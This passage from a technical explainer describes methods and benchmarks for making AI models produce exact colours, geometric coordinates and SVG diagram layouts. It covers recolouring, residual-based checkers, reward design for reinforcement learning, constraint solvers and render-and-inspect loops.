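An automated checker can calculate the contrast of every combination and return the failures to the model, which then corrects the code. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the checker also needs the right inputs. It needs the text size, because the minimum contrast falls to 3 for text of at least 24 pixels, or about 19 pixels if bold. It also needs the colours that appear on the screen. Black text at 50% opacity on white looks mid-grey and has a contrast of about 4, although the page's code sets it to black. The contrast of text over a photograph or gradient varies from place to place, and WebAIM recommends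 testing where it is lowest.

### Getting the colour right

The most reliable way to colour a logo, a button or a flat background exactly is to set the colour value in code. This also works for part of a picture. For example, an image generator can draw a shop front with a blank sign, and ordinary software can then place the logo on it in the exact brand colour. But the logo may look pasted on because it lacks the scene's shadows and reflections.

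If the object is already in the picture, software can recolour it afterwards. For a flat shape, it replaces every pixel inside the outline with the requested value. For a shaded object, it has to keep the differences between light and dark, which it can do by shifting all the pixels by the same amount in CIELAB:

new colour = old colour + (requested colour − average colour of the object)

Suppose a generator was asked for a #1E90FF mug and the result has an average colour of (53, 12, −52). The requested colour is (59, 10, −63), so the software adds 6 to the lightness and subtracts 2 from the green-to-red value and 11 from the blue-to-yellow value. A pixel in shadow at (38, 8, −38) becomes (44, 6, −49). The average now matches the request, and the shadow is still 15 units darker than the average.

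The match is exact apart from rounding, unless some of the new colours are too strong for a screen to display. The software then has to replace them with weaker ones, which changes the average. If the outline misses the handle, the handle keeps its old colour, and if the outline is slightly too small, a thin fringe of the old colour remains around the mug. The blue reflection on the table doesn't change either.

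An image generator can recolour an object without an outline, and it may adjust the reflections too. But it redraws the picture, so other parts may change. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) found visible colour shifts in some photographs that Nano Banana 2 had only been asked to restore. The new colour may also be wrong. In *Flux 2 hex color code not consistent?*, UnrealCouture reports that when they tried to recolour white clothes for product photographs with FLUX.2, the colours often differed considerably from the requested hex code and varied between attempts.

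A user can also guide the generator with more than a written code. One way is to supply a reference image in the right colour, but Xie and colleagues note that the generator may also copy the image's style or texture, so a sample of blue velvet could produce a velvet mug. A method such as NumColor avoids this because its vectors represent only colour. However, the colour can still spread to nearby objects, and a sunflower may stay yellow when the prompt asks for green. Both kinds of guidance make the right colour more likely but do not guarantee it.

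Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.2, advises users to link each code to a particular object, as in "the mug in color #FF0000", and to check the colour of the result when accuracy matters. A program can do this check automatically and request a new image whenever the colour is outside the tolerance. If each image has a probability p of passing, the probability that at least one of n images passes is:

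1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At FLUX.2-4B's success rate of 34%, five attempts would include at least one success 87% of the time. At the 58% it reached after hex training, they would do so 99% of the time. These figures are too optimistic because they assume that every prompt is equally hard. Most attempts at a mug might pass while every attempt at a green sunflower fails, so the program needs a limit on the number of attempts.

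The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the value in code | The exact colour in flat, opaque areas | The value may be a poor choice, or the result may not fit the scene |
| Recolouring an outlined region | The exact colour if the region is flat, or the right average if it is shaded and a screen can show the new colours | The outline may be wrong, and reflections keep the old colour |
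| Guiding the generator with a reference | Nothing | The colour may be wrong or spread, and an image may also pass on its texture |
| Measuring and retrying | Any accepted image is within the tolerance, if the program measured the right object | No image may pass |

The last method also works well with the second. A program can generate several mugs, keep the one whose colour is closest to the request and then shift its pixels by the small remaining difference. A small shift is less likely to produce colours that a screen can't display, and it leaves a less visible fringe where the outline is slightly wrong.

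## Placing points that satisfy geometric constraints

A point in a geometric figure often has to meet several constraints at once, unlike a colour, which has one target value. Moving the point to satisfy one constraint can break another.

Suppose a user asks for an equilateral triangle with sides of 100 units and two corners at (0, 0) and (100, 0). A third corner at (50, 87) looks right, but the two sides that meet there are √(50² + 87²) ≈ 100.34 units long. With the corner at (50, 86.6), they are about 0.002 units too short. The exact height, 50 × √3 = 86.6025…, cannot be written as a finite decimal.

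Software can check such a figure by computing a residual for each constraint, the amount by which the figure violates it. It then adds up the squared residuals and compares the total with a tolerance, here 0.001.

| Third corner | Residuals of the three sides | Sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 87) | 0, 0.344, 0.344 | 0.237 | Fails |
| (50, 86.6) | 0, 0.0022, 0.0022 | 0.00001 | Passes |

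The height can be off by about 0.026 before the triangle fails. A fixed tolerance is stricter for large figures than for small ones. If the sides had to be 1 unit long instead of 100, a corner at (0.5, 0.87) would pass with a total of 0.00002, although the triangle has the same shape as the one that failed.

### From a description to coordinates

Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Geometric Law*, tested whether language models can place points in much more complicated figures. The team, from Huawei, built a geometry library called PyGeoX and used it to make 300 problems in three tiers of 100. Easy problems have about 8 constraints, medium ones 10 and hard ones 16. Each test goes as follows:

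1. The model reads a description of the figure in English.
2. It reasons about the figure and writes a Python program, which can use standard libraries for numerical work.
3. Software runs the program, which has 90 seconds to return a position for every point and a radius for every circle.
4. PyGeoX computes the residuals. The answer is correct if their squares add up to less than 0.001.

The model gets one attempt and can't use PyGeoX itself. The table gives the share of problems solved, including 86 further problems adapted from a middle-school geometry test.

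| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | School problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 55% | 37% | 18% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 62% | 50% | 41% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 39% | 25% | 64% |
| Proprietary-A | 53% | 57% | 37% | 65% |
| Proprietary-B, with reasoning | 55% | 54% | 38% | 77% |
| Proprietary-C, with reasoning | 61% | 49% | 51% | 81% |

The paper's appendix names only DeepSeek-V3.2 and leaves the other three commercial systems anonymous, including the one that solved 51% of the hard problems. The tests date from January 2026, so current frontier models may do considerably better.

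The models scored low even though each could run a numerical optimiser, which adjusts a set of values to make an error as small as possible, and the prompt included a worked example that used one. The generated problems should also have had solutions, because the researchers discarded any that PyGeoX's own solver couldn't satisfy. But an optimiser only minimises the error that the program defines. The model has to turn every requirement in the description into a correct formula, and if it leaves one out, the optimiser can return points that violate it. Some programs may also have run out of time or settled on a poor solution.

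In one hard problem, a circle passes through the corners of a regular pentagon and touches the sides of a square. The pentagon's diagonal BD must be perpendicular to a diagonal of the square. The trained Qwen3-8B set the circle's radius to 1 and placed the square's corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The square's diagonal then rises at 45°, so BD must fall at 45°.

The model put B at (1, 0), or 0° on the circle. In a regular pentagon, D has to be 144° further round, but the perpendicular line from B meets the circle at 90°. The model identified this conflict but still put D at 90°, which broke the pentagon. Nothing in the problem required B to be at 0°. Turning the pentagon 27° clockwise puts B at −27° and D at 117°, which satisfies both conditions. Using Python to calculate the positions to many decimal places would not have corrected the error, because the model had already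 put B in the wrong place.

Newer models have trouble too. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-lite on drawing the figures for olympiad problems. A vision-language model rated the drawings for faithfulness, and none of the tested models scored above 53.2 out of 100. Gemini's drawing code compiled most often, about 59% of the time, but its drawings scored below average.

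### Rewarding partly correct figures

Cabral and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 medium problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the training favoured the attempts that received higher rewards than the others. The reward therefore has to separate better attempts from worse ones, even when all eight are wrong.

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct figure and 0 for anything else. If all eight attempts fail, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

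Another common reward uses the total error:

reward = e^(−(sum of squared residuals) / 10)

If a figure's four constraints have residuals of 0, 0, 0 and 10, its reward is e^(−100/10), or about 0.00005. A figure with four residuals of 10 also gets a reward near zero, so the model receives almost no credit for the three constraints it satisfied in the first.

The researchers' own reward scores each constraint separately and takes the average:

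reward = average of e^(−residual / 0.1)

The first three constraints each score 1 and the last scores almost 0, so the average is 0.75. The figure that violates all four constraints still gets almost 0. On 3,893 partly correct solutions, the reward based on total error was below 0.1 in 60% of cases, while the averaged reward was between 0.1 and 0.9 in 97%.

The drawback of partial credit is that it adds little reward for correcting the last errors in a figure. A figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints can get a reward of 0.875 although it is wrong. If all 16 residuals are 0.01, their squares add up to 0.0016 and the figure fails, but its reward is still 0.90. A model trained with partial credit alone solved only 9% of the hard problems, half as many as before training.

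The full reward therefore includes a bonus for complete success:

reward = 6 × average of e^(−residual / 0.1) + 4 if the figure is correct − a penalty of up to 4

The figure that satisfies 14 of 16 constraints now scores about 5.25, while a correct one scores almost 10. The penalty applies to degenerate figures, such as one with all its points in the same place. That drawing is useless, but it meets every requirement that two sides be equal, because all its lengths are 0.

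| Reward used in training | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18% |
| Partial credit alone | 9% |
| Total error alone | 10% |
| Total error with bonus and penalty | 18% |
| Complete success only | 35% |
| Partial credit with bonus and penalty | 41% |

Partial credit's 41% is clearly better than the 18% for total error with the same bonus and penalty. Its lead over rewarding only complete success is six problems out of 100, which could easily be chance, especially since the researchers trained only one model with each reward and the two models were within a point of each other on the easy and medium tiers. However, the model trained with partial credit wrote about 23% fewer tokens per problem.

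### Has the model learned geometry?

Cabral and colleagues argue that their model "internalised" geometric law instead of memorising examples. They point out that about 90% of its correct solutions to hard problems derive the points step by step, as with a ruler and compass, without an optimiser. Its score also rose on the school problems, which are worded differently and include constraints absent from its training. The hard tier allows more than 10¹⁷ configurations, far too many to memorise from 10,000 examples.

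There are too many configurations for a model to memorise whole problems, but it can still improve by learning a small number of reusable recipes. One is to put the centre of a circle at the origin and the first point on the horizontal axis. This works for many figures, but it caused the mistake with the pentagon. The improvement on the school problems, from 57% to 66%, is about eight problems and could also be chance.

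Python also did the exact arithmetic throughout. For a coordinate of √3, the model calls a square-root function instead of producing the digits 1.7320508 itself. The training made the model better at choosing a construction and turning it into code. But every test allowed Python, so the scores don't measure how accurate the model's coordinates would be if it had to write them itself.

A high score also depends on how the checker defines each shape. One easy problem asks for an isosceles trapezoid ABCD with CD perpendicular to AC. In the published reasoning, the model puts A at (−a, 0), B at (−a, −b), C at (a, 0) and D at (a, b). The diagonals of an isosceles trapezoid are always equal, but if a is 2 and b is 1, these are 4 and 4.47. The figure is a parallelogram, yet the solution got the full reward. PyGeoX apparently checked only for parallel bases and equal legs, which a parallelogram also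 has.

A model with a general understanding of geometry should do about equally well when the notation changes. Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, gave eleven models 158 school-level problems, each stated in equivalent versions using ordinary geometric language, coordinates and vectors. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 60%, 53% and 46% right, respectively, and solved only 40% of the problems in all three forms. GPT-5.1 was more consistent, at 54%, 56% and 50%.

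The models' accuracy rose by up to 52 percentage points when they were told to restate a vector problem in ordinary geometric language before solving it. Some models could therefore solve the problems but failed when the notation changed. The weakest models did not benefit. Jawandhia and colleagues did not test the model trained with PyGeoX, so their results give reason to doubt broad claims about learned geometry but are not direct evidence against that model.

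### Geometry without working

The models in the PyGeoX tests could reason and write code. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much geometry models can do without either. It asked more than 45 models 2,500 simple questions about points with whole-number coordinates and required them to give only the final answer, in a fixed format.

A typical question is whether the angle ABC is a right angle. Suppose A is at (1, 4), B at (3, 1) and C at (9, 5). Going from B to A means moving (−2, 3), and going from B to C means moving (6, 4). The angle is right if the products of these movements add up to 0:

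(−2) × 6 + 3 × 4 = 0

Moving C up by one unit changes the sum to 3 and the angle to about 84°. The calculation is short, but the models could not write it out. They averaged 52% on yes-or-no text questions about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, which is about chance. The best model in a group that included GPT-4.1 got about 65% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 74.5% for people.

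The human results also show that people can judge shapes well by eye without getting exact numbers. People saw pictures of the points on a grid, and the researchers took the majority answer of three people for each question. These answers were right for 92% of the questions about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles. But on questions about the length of a line or the point where two lines cross, none were within the allowed 0.5 units.

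For models that read images, the vision encoder can supply some of the missing information. Abdullaeva and colleagues attached a simple classifier to the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and trained it on eight kinds of yes-or-no question. On complete figures, the classifier got 93% right with the encoder unchanged and 97% when training could also adjust the encoder. It had 10,000 training images for each kind of question, which gave it much more specific practice than the language models had. Training language models on the questions did not by itself give them the same ability.

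### A workspace inside the model

Another way to teach a model geometry is to let it store positions as numbers instead of text. Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, added a small network to Qwen3-1.7B, which increased its size by 4.4%, and connected it to a table of objects. The system works in four steps:

1. For each object in the description, the model adds an empty entry to the table.
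2. The added network fills in the object's position, rotation and size, along with 32 numbers that describe its shape.
3. When the description moves or turns an object, the network predicts the change, and the software adds it to the stored values.
4. Before the model answers a question, a special token hides all the earlier text, so the model has to rely on the table.

The last step prevents the model from ignoring the table and working from the description instead. For example, if a triangle starts at a horizontal position of −0.6 and moves 0.8 to the right, towards a cup at 0.2, a model that can still read the description could add −0.6 and 0.8 as ordinary text.

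The model answered 71% of 300 new problems correctly. Accuracy fell to 38% when the researchers replaced the final table entries with zeros and to 36% when they used random values, so the model was using the table. Giving it the exact entries instead of its own barely changed accuracy, at 70%, so most of the remaining errors came from reading the table rather than filling it in. The model was almost always right about which object was nearest or to the left of another, but it correctly answered only 55% of the questions about contact and gaps between outlines.

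These comparisons all use the modified model, so they don't show that the workspace is better than ordinary written reasoning. The additions also made the model somewhat worse at predicting normal English text. The model draws shapes by blending about 50 basic outlines, so it can draw an umbrella without having practised one, but not a heart or a spoon.

The table stores values without rounding them to text, but the network still estimates those values. On average, final positions were off by 0.03 in a scene that runs from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 3 units in a scene 200 units wide. The corner at (50, 87) in the triangle example was off by only 0.4 and still didn't satisfy the constraint. This kind of workspace can help a model keep track of a layout, but the model can't yet place points precisely enough for a geometric construction.

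### Leaving the coordinates to a solver

In the opposite approach, the model only states the constraints, and a solver finds the coordinates. For the equilateral triangle, the model would write that AB, BC and CA are each 100 units long. With A at (0, 0) and B at (100, 0), the third corner (x, y) has to satisfy two equations:

- x² + y² = 100²
- (x − 100)² + y² = 100²

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 200x − 10,000 = 0, so x = 50. Then y² = 7,500, so y is about 86.6025 or −86.6025. Both values give a valid triangle, so the software has to choose one unless the user has specified which way the triangle points.

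Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MagicGeo*, built a system that works this way for school geometry:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, translates the description into points and constraints. Its prompt contains a manual of the constraints that the solver understands.
2. The solver searches for coordinates that satisfy them all. If it finds none, the model receives feedback and tries the translation again, up to five times.
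3. The model writes drawing code that uses the solved coordinates.

The researchers tested it on 220 problems from high-school entrance exams and checked the translations by hand. The model got the points and constraints right in 94.7% of cases without feedback and 98.7% with it. It could also infer constraints that the manual didn't include. For example, from "triangle ABC is inscribed in circle O", it inferred that the three corners must be the same distance from O.

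Feedback from a solver catches only some mistakes. If the model wrongly adds a right angle at A to the equilateral triangle, the constraints contradict each other, and the solver reports that it found no solution. But if the model omits the length of CA, the solver can put C at (100, 100). AB and BC are then 100 units long and both residuals are zero, although CA is about 141 units long.

To find out how much the solver contributed, Wang and colleagues had the language model calculate the coordinates instead. In two published examples, its figures missed required angles of 49° and 120°, while the solver's figures had the correct angles. But average similarity to the original exam diagrams fell only slightly, from 89.9 with the solver to 88.9 without it, and for four-sided figures the version without the solver scored higher.

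These scores come from CLIP, which measures geometric accuracy poorly. *GeoBuildBench* (2026) criticises the test because CLIP compares general appearance and doesn't check whether lines are parallel or perpendicular. A diagram looks almost the same with an angle of 52° instead of 49°. The two examples are therefore better evidence for the solver than the averages are, but they can't show how often it prevents an error.

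Solving can also be slow. MagicGeo usually took seconds, but very complicated figures could take more than an hour. Several of the same researchers then built a faster system, described in *GeoLoom* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its solver moves the free points at random, recalculates the points that depend on them, such as midpoints, and works towards a smaller error. It finished more than 70% of the test figures within 10 seconds.

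Using a solver doesn't in itself make a figure exact. GeoLoom's solver stops when the worst constraint is within about 5% of its required value. It could therefore accept (50, 92) as the third corner of the equilateral triangle, because the two sides that meet there are 104.7 units long instead of 100. The solver may find a more accurate position before it stops, and the user can set a stricter limit, though the solver then takes longer.

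Human checkers judged 76% to 85% of GeoLoom's figures correct, depending on which language model translated the descriptions. With the best model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for the task, the solver got stuck in about 8% of cases, in positions that no small move could improve. These cases made up more than half of that version's failures, so using a solver introduced errors of its own. These results can't be compared directly with MagicGeo's 98.7%, which measures the translation rather than the finished figure and comes from different problems.

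### How much should the model delegate?

Cabral and colleagues object that using a solver reduces the language model to a translator, and that this approach fails when a request needs a constraint the solver doesn't support. GeoLoom has this limitation. Its language can set angles and compare lengths or angles, but it has no constraint for area and covers only flat figures.

PyGeoX supports 35 types of object and 38 relationships. It accepts equations and inequalities between calculated properties, so a user can require one line to be at least as long as another, or the perimeter of a pentagon to have the same numerical value as the area of a circle. For the two lines, the residual is 0 if the first is long enough and otherwise equals the shortfall, so a line of 40 units that should be at least 50 has a residual of 10.

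The objection thus applies to solvers with small vocabularies, not to delegation in general. Cabral and colleagues withheld PyGeoX from the models they tested because they wanted the models to learn geometry rather than the library's commands. They therefore didn't test whether Qwen3-8B would have solved more hard problems by writing constraints for PyGeoX. That comparison would be more useful to someone who needs a correct figure.

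A model can also plan the construction and leave the coordinates to a tool. *Draw2Think* (2026) gives a model access to GeoGebra, a geometry program, with the instruction "Construct, don't compute". For the equilateral triangle, the model would request a circle around A that passes through B, a circle around B that passes through A, and a point where the two circles cross. GeoGebra calculates the position of that point, so the model never has to write 86.6025. The model still has to choose which circles to draw and which of the two crossings to use.

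When a figure is built step by step, software can also check each step. In *VeriGeo* (2026), a program runs each construction step and raises an error if a stated relation doesn't hold, for instance when a point that should lie on a line is too far from it. The agents in *GeoBuildBench* can use such checks to repair their figures. Catching a misplaced point early matters because every later point that depends on it will also be wrong, and a large total error at the end doesn't show where the construction first went wrong.

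## Drawing diagrams as vector code

The positions of a flowchart's parts depend on one another, like the points of a geometric figure, because each arrow has to end where a box begins. A language model can draw a flowchart by writing SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a format that stores an image as shapes with numerical coordinates. A renderer, such as the one in every web browser, draws each shape exactly where the code specifies, so if a box or an arrow is out of place, a number in the code is wrong. Labels are a partial exception. The code sets their position and font size, but their width can change if the computer lacks the specified font and substitutes another.

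### Two boxes and an arrow

Suppose a diagram has a canvas, or drawing area, 400 pixels wide and 240 high. It contains two boxes of 120 by 40 pixels, joined by an arrow. Leaving out colours, text alignment and the arrowhead, the code is:

```
<rect x="40" y="60" width="120" height="40"/>
<rect x="260" y="140" width="120" height="40"/>
<text x="320" y="160">Results</text>
<line x1="160" y1="80" x2="260" y2="160"/>
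```

The first line draws box A and the second draws box B, each positioned by its top left corner. The third puts a label in the centre of B. The arrow starts at the middle of A's right side, (160, 80), and ends at the middle of B's left side, (260, 160).

To move B 20 pixels to the right, a model has to change three numbers:

- the x of the box, from 260 to 280
- the x of the label, from 320 to 340
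- the x of the arrow's end, from 260 to 280

Nothing in the code links them. If the model changes only the first, the label is off-centre and the arrow stops 20 pixels short of the box, but the file still renders without an error. Any other arrow that touched B would need a new endpoint too. The move also puts B's right side at x = 400, the edge of the canvas, which cuts off half the thickness of the box's outline.

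A program can calculate the dependent values from the boxes instead:

```
a = {"x": 40, "y": 60, "w": 120, "h": 40}
b = {"x": 280, "y": 140, "w": 120, "h": 40}
start = (a["x"] + a["w"], a["y"] + a["h"] / 2)
end = (b["x"], b["y"] + b["h"] / 2)
label = (b["x"] + b["w"] / 2, b["y"] + b["h"] / 2)
```

The points where arrows attach to a box are called anchors. The program computes them, so moving B takes one change, and the label and arrow update automatically. But the formulas always join A's right side to B's left side. If the designer moves B directly below A, to (40, 200), the arrow runs from (160, 80) to (40, 220) and cuts through both boxes. The model then has to choose different sides or write a rule that chooses them.

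A layout engine also computes the positions of the boxes. It receives relations, such as "A leads to B", and returns coordinates for everything. In Graphviz, a free program of this kind, the line `A -> B` draws two labelled ovals joined by an arrow, and the setting `shape=box` turns the ovals into boxes. *GeoSVG-RL* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a layout engine to position the boxes, labels and arrows in 48,000 training diagrams. The user has less control, however. Adding one box can make the engine rearrange the others, so a designer who needs B at exactly x = 280 is better off with computed anchors or a constraint solver.

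### Resemblance and correctness

In most published tests, models write the SVG code directly. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 2,377 queries based on 300 icons from a public library. The researchers sorted the icons into three levels by the number of paths and curve control points, and the use of complicated drawing commands. The table shows the results of two leading models of the time. In the first task, the models read the code and answered multiple-choice questions about colours, shapes, positions and quantities.

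| Task | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the picture | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.2% | 47.4% | 33.3% |
| Questions about the picture | GPT-4o | 82.7% | 35.5% | 42.2% |
| Repairing broken code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 75.0% | 69.0% |
| Repairing broken code | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Changing colours, positions and effects | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.7% | 59.7% | 52.6% |
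| Changing colours, positions and effects | GPT-4o | 78.5% | 50.6% | 42.7% |

Performance fell as the drawings became more complex, more in some tasks than in others. Claude's score fell only seven points on repairs, but on questions about the picture it fell most of the way to 25%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-4o's apparent recovery on the hard questions may be chance, because there seem to have been only 45 of them (all the scores at that level are multiples of 1/45).

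When the models had to draw an icon from a description, their scores fell much less. On a measure based on CLIP, which compares images with text, Claude went from 92.9 on easy icons to 88.0 on hard ones. But CLIP measures only resemblance, so a bicycle can score well even if its chain misses the back wheel. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) divides the correctness of SVG code into visual fidelity, geometric precision and how easily a person can edit the result. A drawing can have high visual fidelity and still be imprecise and hard to edit.

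SGP-GenBench, a larger test of drawing from descriptions, also relies on resemblance and on a judge model's ratings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built it from 1,024 captions of photographs, 930 descriptions of single objects and 3,200 prompts that combine objects (*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, 2025). On the combined prompts, the judge model rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 84.8 out of 100 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B at 8.8.

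The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = (similarity + 1) / 2 if the code renders, and 0 if it doesn't

SigLIP, a model like CLIP, computes the similarity between the rendered picture and the description on a scale from −1 to 1. Training raised Qwen's score to 60.8, and its score for the relative positions of objects in a flat picture from 5.2 to 55.7. So rewarding resemblance can teach a model roughly where things go. It also taught the model to add things nobody had requested, such as sprinkles on a cake. Such additions make an illustration richer, but an extra box in a wiring diagram would be a mistake.

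*SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such measures detect errors, using 1,842 pairs in which one candidate was faithful and the other broke a single requirement. CLIP and three similar measures scored the faithful candidate higher in at least 78.9% of pairs that differed in which object was present. They did so in at most 67.2% of pairs that differed in spatial relations or in whether each property belonged to the right object, compared with 50% for guessing. When the test compared two drawings with one description, a widely used version of CLIP ranked fewer than half of the spatial pairs correctly. Many of these errors are more obvious than an arrow that ends 20 pixels short.

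### Frontier models without tools

Models have become much better at drawing recognisable pictures. Simon Willison, a programmer, tests new models by asking for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026), he reported that GPT-6 Astra's pelicans were much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But below its highest reasoning setting, Astra still didn't reliably put the bird's legs on both sides of the frame.

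Mathematical figures are a stricter test. *MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 model configurations 512 tasks, most at university level or above, from 27 branches of mathematics. The models had no tools and wrote their figures in SVG or TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. A figure passed only if it rendered, met every mathematical requirement and got full marks for presentation. The table gives the three best results.

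| Model | Code rendered | Passed on one attempt | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 31.3% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.1% | 26.6% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 22.9% | 27.3% | 15.2% |

About two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's figures rendered properly but still failed. Wrong coordinates may explain some of these failures, but the tasks also require advanced mathematics and have strict presentation rules. In one task, the figure must show the curves that z³ and z³ + z + 1 trace as the complex number z goes round a circle of radius 2, and indicate that each function has three zeros inside the circle. GPT-5.6 Sol got both the circle and the curves wrong. Claude Fable 5, working with tools in a separate trial, didn't draw and label both curves correctly and left out the conclusion about the zeros.

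Two other studies give more direct evidence of errors in coordinates. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 often wrote overcomplicated TikZ code with miscalculated coordinates, which rendered without an error message but produced a wrong diagram. *Diagram-MMU* (2026) tested models on turning pictures of scientific diagrams into code. Scores for the positions and sizes of objects dropped sharply, especially for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Seed 2.0 Pro, even though a diagram could look plausible as a whole.

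A model editing an existing drawing has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone. Gupta and Hebbar (2026), in *Vector-Bench*, damaged 40 SVG scenes and asked 34 models to repair them from descriptions such as "the train door is sitting too far to the right". The models received the code but no picture, and each scene had about 60 objects they were not supposed to touch. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, fully repairing 15% of the scenes. Across all the models, 32 of 1,360 attempts succeeded, although half of the attempts included at least one correct repair.

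Repairs could pass without restoring the exact coordinates. If the damage had moved a door by 20 pixels on a large canvas, a repair within about 10 pixels of the original position was enough. Multiplying the tolerances by 1.5 raised the number of successes only from 32 to 46. The limit on reply length, which was between 4,096 and 7,002 tokens, did more harm than the tolerances and cut off 40% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers. Of the 25 valid files Claude returned, six (24%) passed. But HY 3, an open model, returned a valid file every time and only 7.5% of them passed, so the limit doesn't explain most of the failures.

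### Training a model with a geometry checker

GeoSVG-RL replaces resemblance with measurements of the finished drawing. Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open programming model, and first trained it on examples of box-and-arrow diagrams with three to eight boxes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each round goes as follows:

1. From the description, a planner writes a layout plan with the size and position of every box, its label, and the sides where each arrow attaches.
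2. The model writes four versions of the SVG code from this plan.
3. A web browser renders each version, and the checker reads the positions of the boxes, labels and arrows from the result and from the code.
4. The checker scores each version, and the training favours those that score above the average of the four.

Code that doesn't render fails the first check. Arrow anchors and labels that fit inside their boxes carry the most weight, followed by valid rendering, correct connections and staying on the canvas. An arrow's end counts as correct if it lies within 12 pixels of its anchor. The arrow in the earlier example that stopped 20 pixels short of B would fail, but one that stopped 10 pixels short would pass despite the visible gap.

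The checker measures overflow by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains all the elements:

overflow = area of the rectangle outside the canvas / total area of the rectangle

If B moved to x = 300, its right side would be at 420, 20 pixels beyond the edge. The rectangle around both boxes would be 380 by 120 pixels, so the overflow would be (20 × 120) / (380 × 120), or about 5%.

Each version's result then becomes an advantage, which determines how strongly the training favours or discourages it:

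advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the four versions score 3, 4, 4 and 5, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. For the first 500 of 1,500 updates, training concentrated on arrows, labels and connections. The canvas got more weight afterwards, because increasing its weight too early made training unstable.

Li and colleagues compared the result with two specialised systems. VFig, from *VFIG* (2026), converts pictures of figures into SVG, and AutoFigure-Edit illustrates scientific texts. The second column shows Li and colleagues' model before reinforcement learning.

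| Measure | Before | GeoSVG-RL | VFig | AutoFigure-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code renders | 88.1% | 92.3% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Whole drawing on the canvas | 83.8% | 89.7% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Overflow (lower is better) | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Arrow ends at their anchors | 43.2% | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| Labels inside their boxes | 39.8% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Connections (F1) | 47.3 | 90.4 | 85.7 | 86.9 |

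F1 combines the share of drawn connections that are right with the share of required connections that are present. If a diagram needs five arrows and the model draws five, four of them right, both shares are 80% and so is F1.

The training nearly doubled the share of correct arrow ends and more than doubled the share of labels inside their boxes. GeoSVG-RL's lead over the other systems is much smaller, at 1.2 points for arrows. The comparison also favours GeoSVG-RL, because its training diagrams and the test diagrams came from the researchers' own generator, while VFig and AutoFigure-Edit were built for other tasks. The comparison included no frontier model, so it can't show whether special training still helps when the strongest general models are available.

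The layout plan and the rendering of the code both contributed to the improvement. In a variant without the layout plan, only 62.4% of arrow ends were correct. In another, the checker read the code without rendering it, and the share of labels inside their boxes fell from 83.0% to 65.4%, because the code alone doesn't give the width of the text.

Even after training, about one arrow end in five was in the wrong place. A diagram with five arrows has ten ends, and if errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 9% of the time (0.786¹⁰ ≈ 0.09). The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the harder diagrams. Training with a checker makes a good first attempt more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular drawing will be right.

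### Rendering, inspecting and correcting

A checker can also be used each time the model draws, most simply by scoring several versions and keeping the best. When Li and colleagues did this with their model before reinforcement learning, the share of correct arrow ends rose from 43.2% to 61.7%. Reinforcement learning achieved 78.6% and only has to be done once, whereas this method requires the model to write several versions of every drawing.

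Another way is to correct the drawing using screenshots. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes using Google's Gemini 4 Neon to design an SVG poster about the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. Some of the text didn't fit the rounded shapes behind it. The model couldn't detect this because Google's AI Studio, where it was running, doesn't render SVG. Willison sent it screenshots of the faults, and the model corrected them.

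FigTree, a system that Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present in *Figures as Programs*, automates this loop for figures in research papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the code and Gemini 3.1 Pro inspects it:

1. Claude divides the figure into regions, and divides those again until each is simple enough to draw with a short piece of code.
2. Each piece comes back with the space it occupies and a list of named ports, the points where arrows from outside may attach.
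3. At the next level up, Claude positions the pieces and draws the arrows between their ports.
4. Gemini receives both the rendered picture and the code. It describes any fault, identifies the element that causes it and suggests a repair.
5. Claude changes only that element, and the software renders the piece again. This can happen up to three times.

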